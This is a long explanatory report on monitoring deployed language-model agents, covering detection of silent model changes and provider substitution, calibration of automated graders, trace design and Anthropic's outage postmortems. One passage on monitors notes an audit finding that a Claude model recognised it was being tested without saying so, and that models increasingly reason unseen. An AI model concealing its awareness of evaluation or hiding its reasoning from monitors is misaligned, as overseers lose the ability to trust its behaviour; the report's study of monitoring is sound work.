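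Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and their revised results confirm part of the criticism. The June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy was no better than guessing. But the March version's 84.0% accuracy was much better than guessing. The two groups chose different composite numbers, which may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30, leaving only difficult ones. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the rest.

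The critics also objected to how the study scored programming. The study counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version added text around its code, which could make a correct program fail. Such a failure is not evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but it would still have broken an application that ran the output directly. The critics accepted that changed behaviour and lost ability can affect users in much the same way.

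The study provides good evidence that switching versions can change a system's behaviour substantially, but little evidence of a general decline, since results improved on some tasks. Because it compared versions with different dates in their names, it did not test whether a model can change while its name stays the same.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues checked for chance variation by repeating the questions to one version, and its answers differed in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases. On one mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, far more than repetition alone would explain.

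Newer models also differ greatly between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 scientific papers and told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 scored 92% of the papers high enough for acceptance, and Opus 5.5 scored 12% that high. Rewording the instructions or changing the surrounding software moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. These results don't show which version judged the papers better.

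### Has the provider changed the model?

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at an updated version, so the user receives a new model without changing anything.

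A model's behaviour can change even when its name should refer to a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model began to refuse two questions it had previously answered. One measure of its bias halved while a closely related one did not change. An average of several measures can hide such a change, so a team should track each one separately.

Repeatedly running a large benchmark can reveal these changes, but it is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the test averages them over a batch of requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods to see how large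 a difference could arise by chance.

In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers then tested 189 hosted models every hour for over four months. To guard against chance and trivial differences, they counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the model's recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI models.

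No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where the provider reveals log-probabilities, which was the case for 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter. It can't show whether a change came from a new model or new hardware, or whether it made the answers better or worse.

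*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities, using the near ties between tokens that make outputs vary. At temperature 0, most short prompts always produce the same first word, but a few produce either of two words. A small change in the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two words stops appearing. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then three more per prompt each day.

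If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row on one prompt 25% of the time, and will do so on all five prompts about 0.1% of the time. Over 23 days, the test detected eight lasting changes among 53 hosted models. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them. The provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly tests would have cost an average of $0.52 per model a year.

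It is harder to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests needed:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that the provider diverts, q is the chance that a diverted reply is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and half of the diverted replies are recognisable, 60 requests give a 95% chance of receiving at least one recognisable reply. But if 5% of the other replies also look diverted, those 60 requests will produce about three false signals, so the tester has to count the replies that look diverted and compare the total with the number expected from an honest provider.

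Honest providers differ too, because they use different temperatures, hidden instructions and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. A tester runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the provider's replies would be from that model. The test first adjusts for a shift that affects all the replies, which is probably due to the provider's settings. It then counts the replies that are still very surprising.

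With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9% of the time across 26 hosted models. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older methods, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison after the researchers adjusted the methods' thresholds to allow for the same range of settings an honest provider might use.

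The new test also missed some substitutions. For one older model of the same size and family, with typical user settings, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it to audit closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

Providers can also harm quality by accident. Infrastructure faults caused the 2025 decline in Claude that Anthropic's tests had missed. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks. A daily test with a few requests can easily miss a fault like this, because most of its requests may reach unaffected servers.

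When a cheap test indicates a change, the publisher can rerun its golden set on the hosted model. Those cases already have agreed answers, so the publisher can learn within hours whether the agent still handles them correctly, without waiting for customers to complain.

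## Can automated graders be trusted to score live output

Live conversations have no agreed answers, unlike the cases in a golden set, so a process that joins testing and monitoring usually scores them with the same automated grader it uses before release. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe such a grader at Meta, for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. They argue that with one grader, any gap between offline and live scores must come from the conversations, but this is true only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on offline and live conversations.

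A grader that does well in testing may be less reliable on live output. During a test, the publisher's grader can check an end date against the date in the test case, but in service it has only the conversation and the tool records. Failures are also rarer in service, so a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Suppose the grader flags 80% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of good ones unflagged (its specificity). If 40% of the conversations in a test set are failures, 91% of its flags will be right. If 4% of live conversations are failures, only 40% will be right, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same.

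### Writing the grading rules

A prompt that asks for a mark out of ten without defining quality leaves the standard up to the grader's model. Meta's grading rules apply to whole conversations because some mistakes, such as an agent asking twice for the same order number, can't be seen in any single reply. Every conversation ends in one of seven defined states, such as full resolution. The rules separate failures the agent could have avoided from those that happened because the business never supplied the necessary information, since different people have to fix them.

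Each grader answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. Fixed logical rules then combine the answers, so the team can change its definition of failure without rewriting every prompt. All the graders take their facts from one versioned store, so no two check the same reply against different price lists.

People rarely know all their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building automated graders. Grading outputs led the participants to change the criteria they were grading by, which the researchers called criteria drift. A reviewer at the publisher might at first mark it acceptable to offer a discount before each cancellation, then decide after reading twenty such offers that they are a nuisance. The first twenty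 labels then need rechecking, and scores from before the change can't be compared with scores from after it.

When a grader and a person disagree, Luo and Gao allow that either may be wrong or that the guideline may be unclear. The team therefore decides in each case whether to correct the label, the grader or the guideline.

### Checking the grader against people

To calibrate a grader, people label a sample of conversations and the team compares their labels with the grader's. At Meta, the first reviewer doesn't see the grader's verdict, because it might influence their label. If the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the grader's reasoning and decides on the label. Senior annotators then audit a sample of these decisions.

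The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If 96% of conversations are good, a grader that never flags anything will agree with people 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A grader that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Human annotators also fall short of 1, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them in *Judge's Verdict* (2025).

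A grader can run in production for a long time without anyone checking its accuracy. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a grader, GPT-4o-mini, that decided whether database queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. Its kappa was 0.42 on 200 random cases and 0.04 on 234 cases drawn mainly from those it had flagged. In the second set, it had rejected 148 of the 192 good queries.

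About two thirds of those false flags occurred because the grader accepted only A to D in a column of letter codes where E and z were also legitimate. Removing the preview of query results from its prompt raised kappa on the 234 cases to 0.37, but the grader then missed 60% of bad queries instead of 14%. Replacing the model with Qwen3.6-27B worked better, giving a kappa of 0.72 on the same cases and 0.94 on the random ones.

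The sample of disputed cases showed how the grader went wrong, but only the random sample could show how well it did on typical cases. A sample of only flagged cases can't measure sensitivity, because it contains none of the failures the grader missed. The publisher handles 10,000 conversations in 20 days. If 400 of them are real failures, then at the error rates above the grader flags 800 conversations and misses 80 failures among the other 9,200. A random sample of 200 from those 9,200 would contain fewer than two missed failures on average, and about one such sample in six would contain none. The team can find more by oversampling suspicious conversations, such as those where the customer soon came back, provided it also keeps a random sample and weights the results.

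A single figure for overall agreement between graders and people can hide large differences between criteria. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that graders disagreed with people most on safety measures, and recommends calibrating each measure separately. Graders' scores also vary from run to run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the average of sensitivity and specificity for a Llama 3.1 grader was 59.1% in single runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Taking a majority vote of three runs raised the average to 61.4%.

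### Correcting the failure rate

Once a team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flagged rate. The flags include the failures the grader caught and its false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

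Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as graders. For the publisher's 10,000 conversations, 8% of which the grader flagged, the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The table's last column shows what happens if false alarms later rise from 5% to 7% of good conversations:

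| Conversations | Number | Flagged at first | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Good | 9,600 | 480 | 672 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 992 |

Before the change, 480 of the 800 flags (60%) are false. After the change, the flagged rate is 9.92%. If the team still corrects for the old specificity of 95%, its estimate of the failure rate rises to about 6.6%, although the agent fails exactly as often as before. The team might then roll back a healthy version.

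Even without such a change, the correction needs many labels. If the team had estimated specificity from only 100 good conversations, the 4% estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With 1,000, the margin would be about 1.9 points. When failures are rare, most labels should go to good conversations, because a small error in specificity shifts the estimate far more than a similar error in sensitivity.

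*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. The researchers measured the grader's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 labelled pairs of comments, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The specificity estimate came from 94 of the labelled pairs, three of which the grader got wrong, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been from about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error, but still had to assume that both error rates were the same across all the pairs.

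The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures the quality of the grader. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. It is also the fraction of a real change in the failure rate that appears in the flagged rate. If the denominator is 0.75, a rise of 2 percentage points in the failure rate raises the flagged rate by 1.5 points.

A set of graders at Meta had been in production for over a year before anyone compared them with audited labels of live traffic. They scored −0.022 on this measure, no better than chance, at detecting failures the agent could have avoided, although every measure of the individual parts had looked acceptable. A team can therefore rely on a grader for a year without learning that it doesn't work. After repeated audits and revisions, the score rose to 0.550, close to the 0.611 of the company's human reviewers.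 The graders scored higher than the reviewers at detecting missing business information (0.686 against 0.553). Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and the guidelines, graders and reviewer training all changed during the period, so it is unclear which change helped.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

A grader's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the same correction could not work for both.

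The publisher runs the same risk when it compares an old version of its agent with a new one that makes different mistakes. A safer method uses labels from each version's own conversations:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all conversations − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ is larger when the grader is better. Suppose people label 500 random live conversations and find failures in 4%. The grader flags 7% of this sample and 8% of all conversations, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer failures than usual. With a λ of 0.39, the estimate rises by 0.39 times the one-point difference, to 4.4%. If the grader raises more false alarms, both flagged rates go up, so the effect on the estimate largely cancels out.

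However, the labels have to be fresh, and the grader helps only modestly. With the error rates in the example, it improves the estimate about as much as 40% more human labels would. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points.

### Has the agent changed, or the grader?

Updating the grader's model can change the scores even when the agent hasn't changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that marked essays. The severity of the marks changed in all five comparisons, and agreement with human markers changed in four. Agreement rose with one update of Claude Sonnet and fell with the next, so a newer grader is not necessarily better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which only one increase in model size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, clearly improved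 accuracy.

A team can detect a changed grader with anchor cases, a fixed set that people have already labelled. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current grader regularly rescores these cases among the live ones. The agent's later behaviour can't affect them, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. Li checks the scores with a betting-based sequential test, like the one in *PACE*. If the alarms for the agent and the anchors go off close together, the method attributes them to the grader, because a changed grader makes the agent alarm unreliable.

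During simulated monitoring, Li switched the grader from one version of Gemini to another, and the method correctly identified a change in the grader in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

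Anchor cases also help when a team chooses to switch graders. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides 32 anchor cases for converting a new grader's scores to the same scale as human scores.

Anchors can't detect every problem, because an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the conversations change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. Suppose the publisher's false alarms rose from 5% to 7% because customers began asking about a new puzzle app that the grading rules don't mention. The anchor cases are older than the app, so their scores would stay the same. Only fresh human labels would reveal the cause, and confirming such a small rise would take about 2,200 labelled good conversations from each period. Reading the new false flags is quicker, since many would mention puzzles.

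### Errors the grader and the agent share

Comparing a grader's scores with people's scores works only if the people know the right answer. If the grader's instructions contained the publisher's old 14-day refund rule, as the agent's did, the grader would approve every wrong refusal, and so would a reviewer who used the same document. Separately checking the rule against the publisher's current policy would help more than using a more capable grader, which would still apply the old rule.

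Models can share errors for less obvious reasons, such as similar training. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a GPT-5.4-mini grader could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. The grader passed for answers written by people but failed for answers written by language models. The study had few reviewers and didn't establish why the results differed, but it gives a good reason to calibrate a grader on the output of the system it will score.

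*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method in which Claude grades its own conversations. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

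Because these figures use another model's judgements as the standard, they leave out any harm that both models fail to recognise. Even with the low false-positive rate, more than 90% of flags will be false if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, so the system also gives each flag a priority for human review. However, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so its blind spots are at least partly different from theirs.

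### The cost of wider coverage

For a small service, human labels would be the main expense, because the automated grader costs so little to run. Li used prices of $0.00156 per call for a strong grader and $0.000195 for a cheap one. At those prices, grading the publisher's 500 daily conversations with the strong grader would cost $0.78 a day, though long agent traces would cost more than the short texts Li assumed.

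A service with a million conversations a day would pay $1,560 for the same coverage. Running the cheap grader on everything and the strong one on a random 20% would cost about $507. Li found that this works only if the monitoring tests each topic separately. When a mild decline affected only one topic and the cheap grader couldn't detect it, a single overall test never found it, even when the strong grader scored 30% of cases.

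Adding a second grader can reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues required both GPT-4o-mini and the better GPT-5.4-mini to flag a query, kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. The two graders disagreed on 154 cases, and GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of them. With three good graders, the researchers accepted only unanimous verdicts and sent the other 10.3% of cases to people. Kappa on the accepted cases was 0.79, compared with 0.73 when a majority decided every case, because the hardest cases had been left out.

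Price is also a poor guide to quality. Qwen3.6-27B agreed with people about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about 1/300 of the cost per call, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in agreement.

### Rules, feedback and internal activity

Ordinary code can check some live results without a grader, such as whether the refund an agent promised matches the refund the tool issued. Badagi and colleagues recommend using such checks first and judging meaning only where necessary. These checks can still be wrong or incomplete.

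User feedback does not depend on the team's instructions, so it can expose errors that the agent and grader share. For example, customers refused a refund under the old 14-day rule would have good reason to complain. But Luo and Gao consider direct feedback unsuitable as the main measure, because few users give it and a small group can account for much of it.

Another kind of monitor reads a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn these numbers into text and another to reconstruct the numbers from that text. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the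 model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity may become more important because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) writes in its *Technical primer* that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

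The publisher can't use this method on a closed model that it rents, because the provider doesn't reveal the internal numbers. It could try the method on an open-weight model, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several popular ones. It would still need labelled conversations to measure how often the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

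## Can a failure seen in service be traced to its cause

A grader or a customer can tell the publisher that its agent gave a wrong answer, but not why. Suppose the agent says that refunds are available for 14 days when the publisher now allows 30. The prompt may still contain the old rule, the search tool may have fetched an outdated help page, the model may have received the right page but not used it, or the provider may have changed the model. The answer is the same in all four cases, but each needs a different fix. Engineers can turn the failure into a test case to check whether a fix worked, but they first have to find the cause.

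### What a trace has to contain

To tell these causes apart, engineers need a record of everything that could have affected the answer. For one run of the publisher's agent, the trace might contain:

| Part of the trace | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model name returned by the provider, prompt 41, cancellation tool 3.2, help pages of 2 August | A change that coincides with the first failures |
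| Input and output of each step | The search query, the page it returned, the full text sent to the model and the reply | The step where the error entered |
| Timing | Customer lookup 0.4 seconds, cancellation timed out after 10 seconds | A slow tool or a repeated call |
| Cost | 6,200 tokens, $0.02 | A loop, or far too much text in the prompt |
| Final outcome | Magazine ends on 31 August, customer complains on 12 September | Whether the run succeeded |

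A trace needs to include the full prompt as sent, not just its version number, because software fills in the prompt before sending it. The template that inserted the current date into Llama 3.2's prompts kept the same version number after midnight, even though the prompts changed. Someone also has to attach the outcome to the right trace, possibly weeks after the run.

The usual way to link the steps is to record each one as a span, an entry with a start time and an end time. Each span has its own number, the number of the span that started it, and a trace number shared by every span in the run. If a call to the cancellation tool times out and the agent calls it again, the trace will show two cancellation spans in the same run. Each program has to pass the trace number on to the next. If the billing department's software drops the number, its part of the run becomes a separate record that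 is hard to match to the conversation.

These links show which step started which, but not where a wrong fact came from. For example, the model may state the old refund period in its sixth step because of a page the agent fetched in its third. Engineers can find this only by comparing the contents of the two steps, so a trace with just names and timings would not help them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products support, defines a common format for traces. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for model calls, tool calls, agent runs and details such as token counts. They have separate fields for the model a customer requested and the model that produced the response, so a trace can show that the provider substituted another model, if the provider reports it honestly. Throughout 2025, the project classed these conventions as in development, so names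 could change between releases. That year it replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a chart that used the old name would have gone blank after the upgrade.

The conventions also recommend that software record the text of prompts and replies only if the team turns this on, because the text may be sensitive. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore know how long each step took and how many tokens it used, but not what the agent read or wrote.

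### Why running the request again may not help

Engineers often start by sending the failed request again, and it often succeeds. If the agent fails in 2% of runs on that request, an engineer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Conditions may also have changed since the failure. The customer's subscription is already cancelled, someone may have corrected the help page, and the server is handling a different batch of requests.

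Software such as Chawla and Koul's can restore some of these conditions by replaying the recorded tool responses and model replies. But replaying a reply doesn't show how often the model would write it again. Engineers need the same model version to measure that, and the provider may have withdrawn it.

### Privacy, storage and sampling

A full trace of the publisher's agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. The team can remove personal details, limit who may open a trace and delete old traces, but each of these measures can hide the cause of a failure. If the customer lookup fails on names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, the team will not see the pattern in traces that replace every name with a code. The customer who asked on 10 August to leave after the September issue could not notice the mistake until September, and by then a team that deletes traces after 14 days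 would have nothing left to examine.

Storage is a problem mainly for large services. At 200 kilobytes per trace, the publisher's 500 daily runs fill about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A service with a million runs a day would fill 73 terabytes a year, so it may keep only a sample of its traces.

The software should keep or discard the trace of each run as a whole. If it kept each step independently with a probability of 10%, it would keep all the steps of a ten-step run only once in ten billion runs. It can choose when the run starts, which is simple but discards failures at the same rate as successes. It can also wait until the run ends and keep every run with an error message or a low grade, plus a random sample of the rest. But a run that ends normally with the wrong date looks like a success, so if the random sample is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the trace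 will be missing when the customer complains.

A sensible compromise is to keep full traces for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, then delete most of that data. Version numbers, timings and outcomes take up little space, so the team can keep them for every run and still compare failure rates between versions a year later.

### What teams record and what they lack

Few teams have such complete records, even for simpler systems. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 data scientists, engineers and business staff. They came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group mapped its system on a poster and described real incidents, including how a problem came to light and how the team found the cause. The researchers then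 counted what the groups recorded systematically:

| Information recorded | Groups (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs the model received in service | 5 |
| Actions taken because of the predictions | 4 |
| Real outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Statistics on the source data | 2 |
| A map of how data pass through the processing steps | 2 |
| Versions of the rules that turn predictions into actions | 1 |

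Faulty data was the main kind of failure, reported by six of the groups. But most groups monitored the predictions, which come at the end of the data pipeline, so a fault in any earlier step can set off the same alarm. One team noticed a drop in the number of predictions and discovered that another system had stopped sending one of the model's inputs. Another took a few months to realise that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

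The search for a cause was mostly manual. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its source data. Another team had software that mapped its processing steps, so when its sample shrank, it could check each filter in turn and quickly found the one responsible.

Teams usually had version records but did not connect them to their alarms. One participant said of a configuration change that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with the sharp shift that follows. Marking every change on the same chart as the measurements would be a useful first step. This would show possible causes but not prove which one was responsible, since a busy team may have made ten changes in the two days before an alarm.

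Some groups had found ways to narrow the search. One treated a change as important only when several signals moved together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions also shifted. It also split its predictions by type of customer. A national holiday should affect only one country, but in one incident the predictions for every type of customer changed at once, which suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied data.

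Leest and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not inspect the participants' dashboards or incident records. Four of the seven groups were also at an early stage of monitoring. The study is better evidence of the kinds of gaps that slow a diagnosis than of how common those gaps are across the industry.

### When a score does not show what to fix

Products built on language models have additional parts that can fail, and van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues found in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) that teams often can't tell which one did. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Most rented models through an API. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

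Sometimes the feedback was too general. A young woman who tested a training chatbot found it patronising. The developers accepted the complaint as valid but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. In other cases, the measurement was precise, but a low score could come from the prompt, the retrieval of documents, the model, the temperature or a combination of them. One practitioner asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved documents support an answer. The only reply was a promise to monitor trends.

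Some teams found it easier to start again than to locate the fault, while others released products with known problems. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding during design how each component is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They also suggest changing one thing at a time and asking experts to explain why an answer is wrong instead of just marking it wrong. They base these recommendations on earlier research and on practices that teams described as successful, not on a trial. One team said keeping its evaluation records had saved it weeks.

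The researchers argue that the nature of language models makes informal human judgement necessary, even if better metrics arrive. This is plausible for qualities such as humour or tone. For the publisher's wrong refund period, however, an engineer with a full trace could see whether the agent had fetched the old page. Part of the problem is therefore missing records, which a team can address.

When the trace leaves several suspects, the team can swap them in and out. Suppose the publisher changed its prompt and its help pages in the same week, and wrong answers about refunds rose from 2% to 20%. It could test all four combinations on the same requests:

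| | Old help pages | New help pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 2% | 3% |
| **New prompt** | 3% | 20% |

An engineer who added each change separately to the old version would see almost no effect and might conclude that neither was the cause. Removing either one from the new version brings the rate back down to 3%, so the two changes cause the extra failures together. Perhaps the new prompt tells the agent to quote the first figure on a page, and the new page begins by mentioning the old rule. Ten changes would have 1,024 combinations, so starting with the failing version and removing one change at a time is more practical than testing every combination.

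### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic had far more resources than these teams, but it also struggled to find out why Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Users who reached a wrong server were likely to return to it with their next message, so some had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

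On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

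The remaining fault, a hidden compiler bug, had begun with an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then give the highest probability to different tokens.

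In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug's behavior also depended on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

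Anthropic learned of the fault from users, whose first reports, in early August, looked like the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when complaints persisted late in the month. It released a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. By 16 September the fix had reached all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud, but not Amazon's.

Anthropic tested changes before release with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups, and it gives several reasons why these did not reveal the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged run could still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, so they could not examine many of the answers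 that drew complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change. Leest and colleagues found the same gap between alarms and version records.

An average can hide such a fault. Suppose 2% of correctly routed requests fail and 12% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 2.08%, which looks normal. Comparing the failure rates of the two types of server would reveal the difference, provided that every trace records which type answered. Customers who rent a model usually don't receive that information, so the publisher could have seen only that some of its answers were worse.

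Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and by planning to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with a slightly less efficient exact one. It also promised tools for investigating reports from users without weakening their privacy.

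### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three separate causes. Anthropic quickly established that its API was unaffected, so the fault had to be in the software around the model. These were the changes responsible:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
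|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after a pause | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Strict limits on length | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change because Claude sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests of the medium setting had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that trade. Users disagreed, because the loss of quality mattered more to them than the company had expected. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed its decision after 34 days.

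Claude Code deleted old reasoning because of a programming error. It normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's pause, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind the work in progress. The repeated deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored input, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

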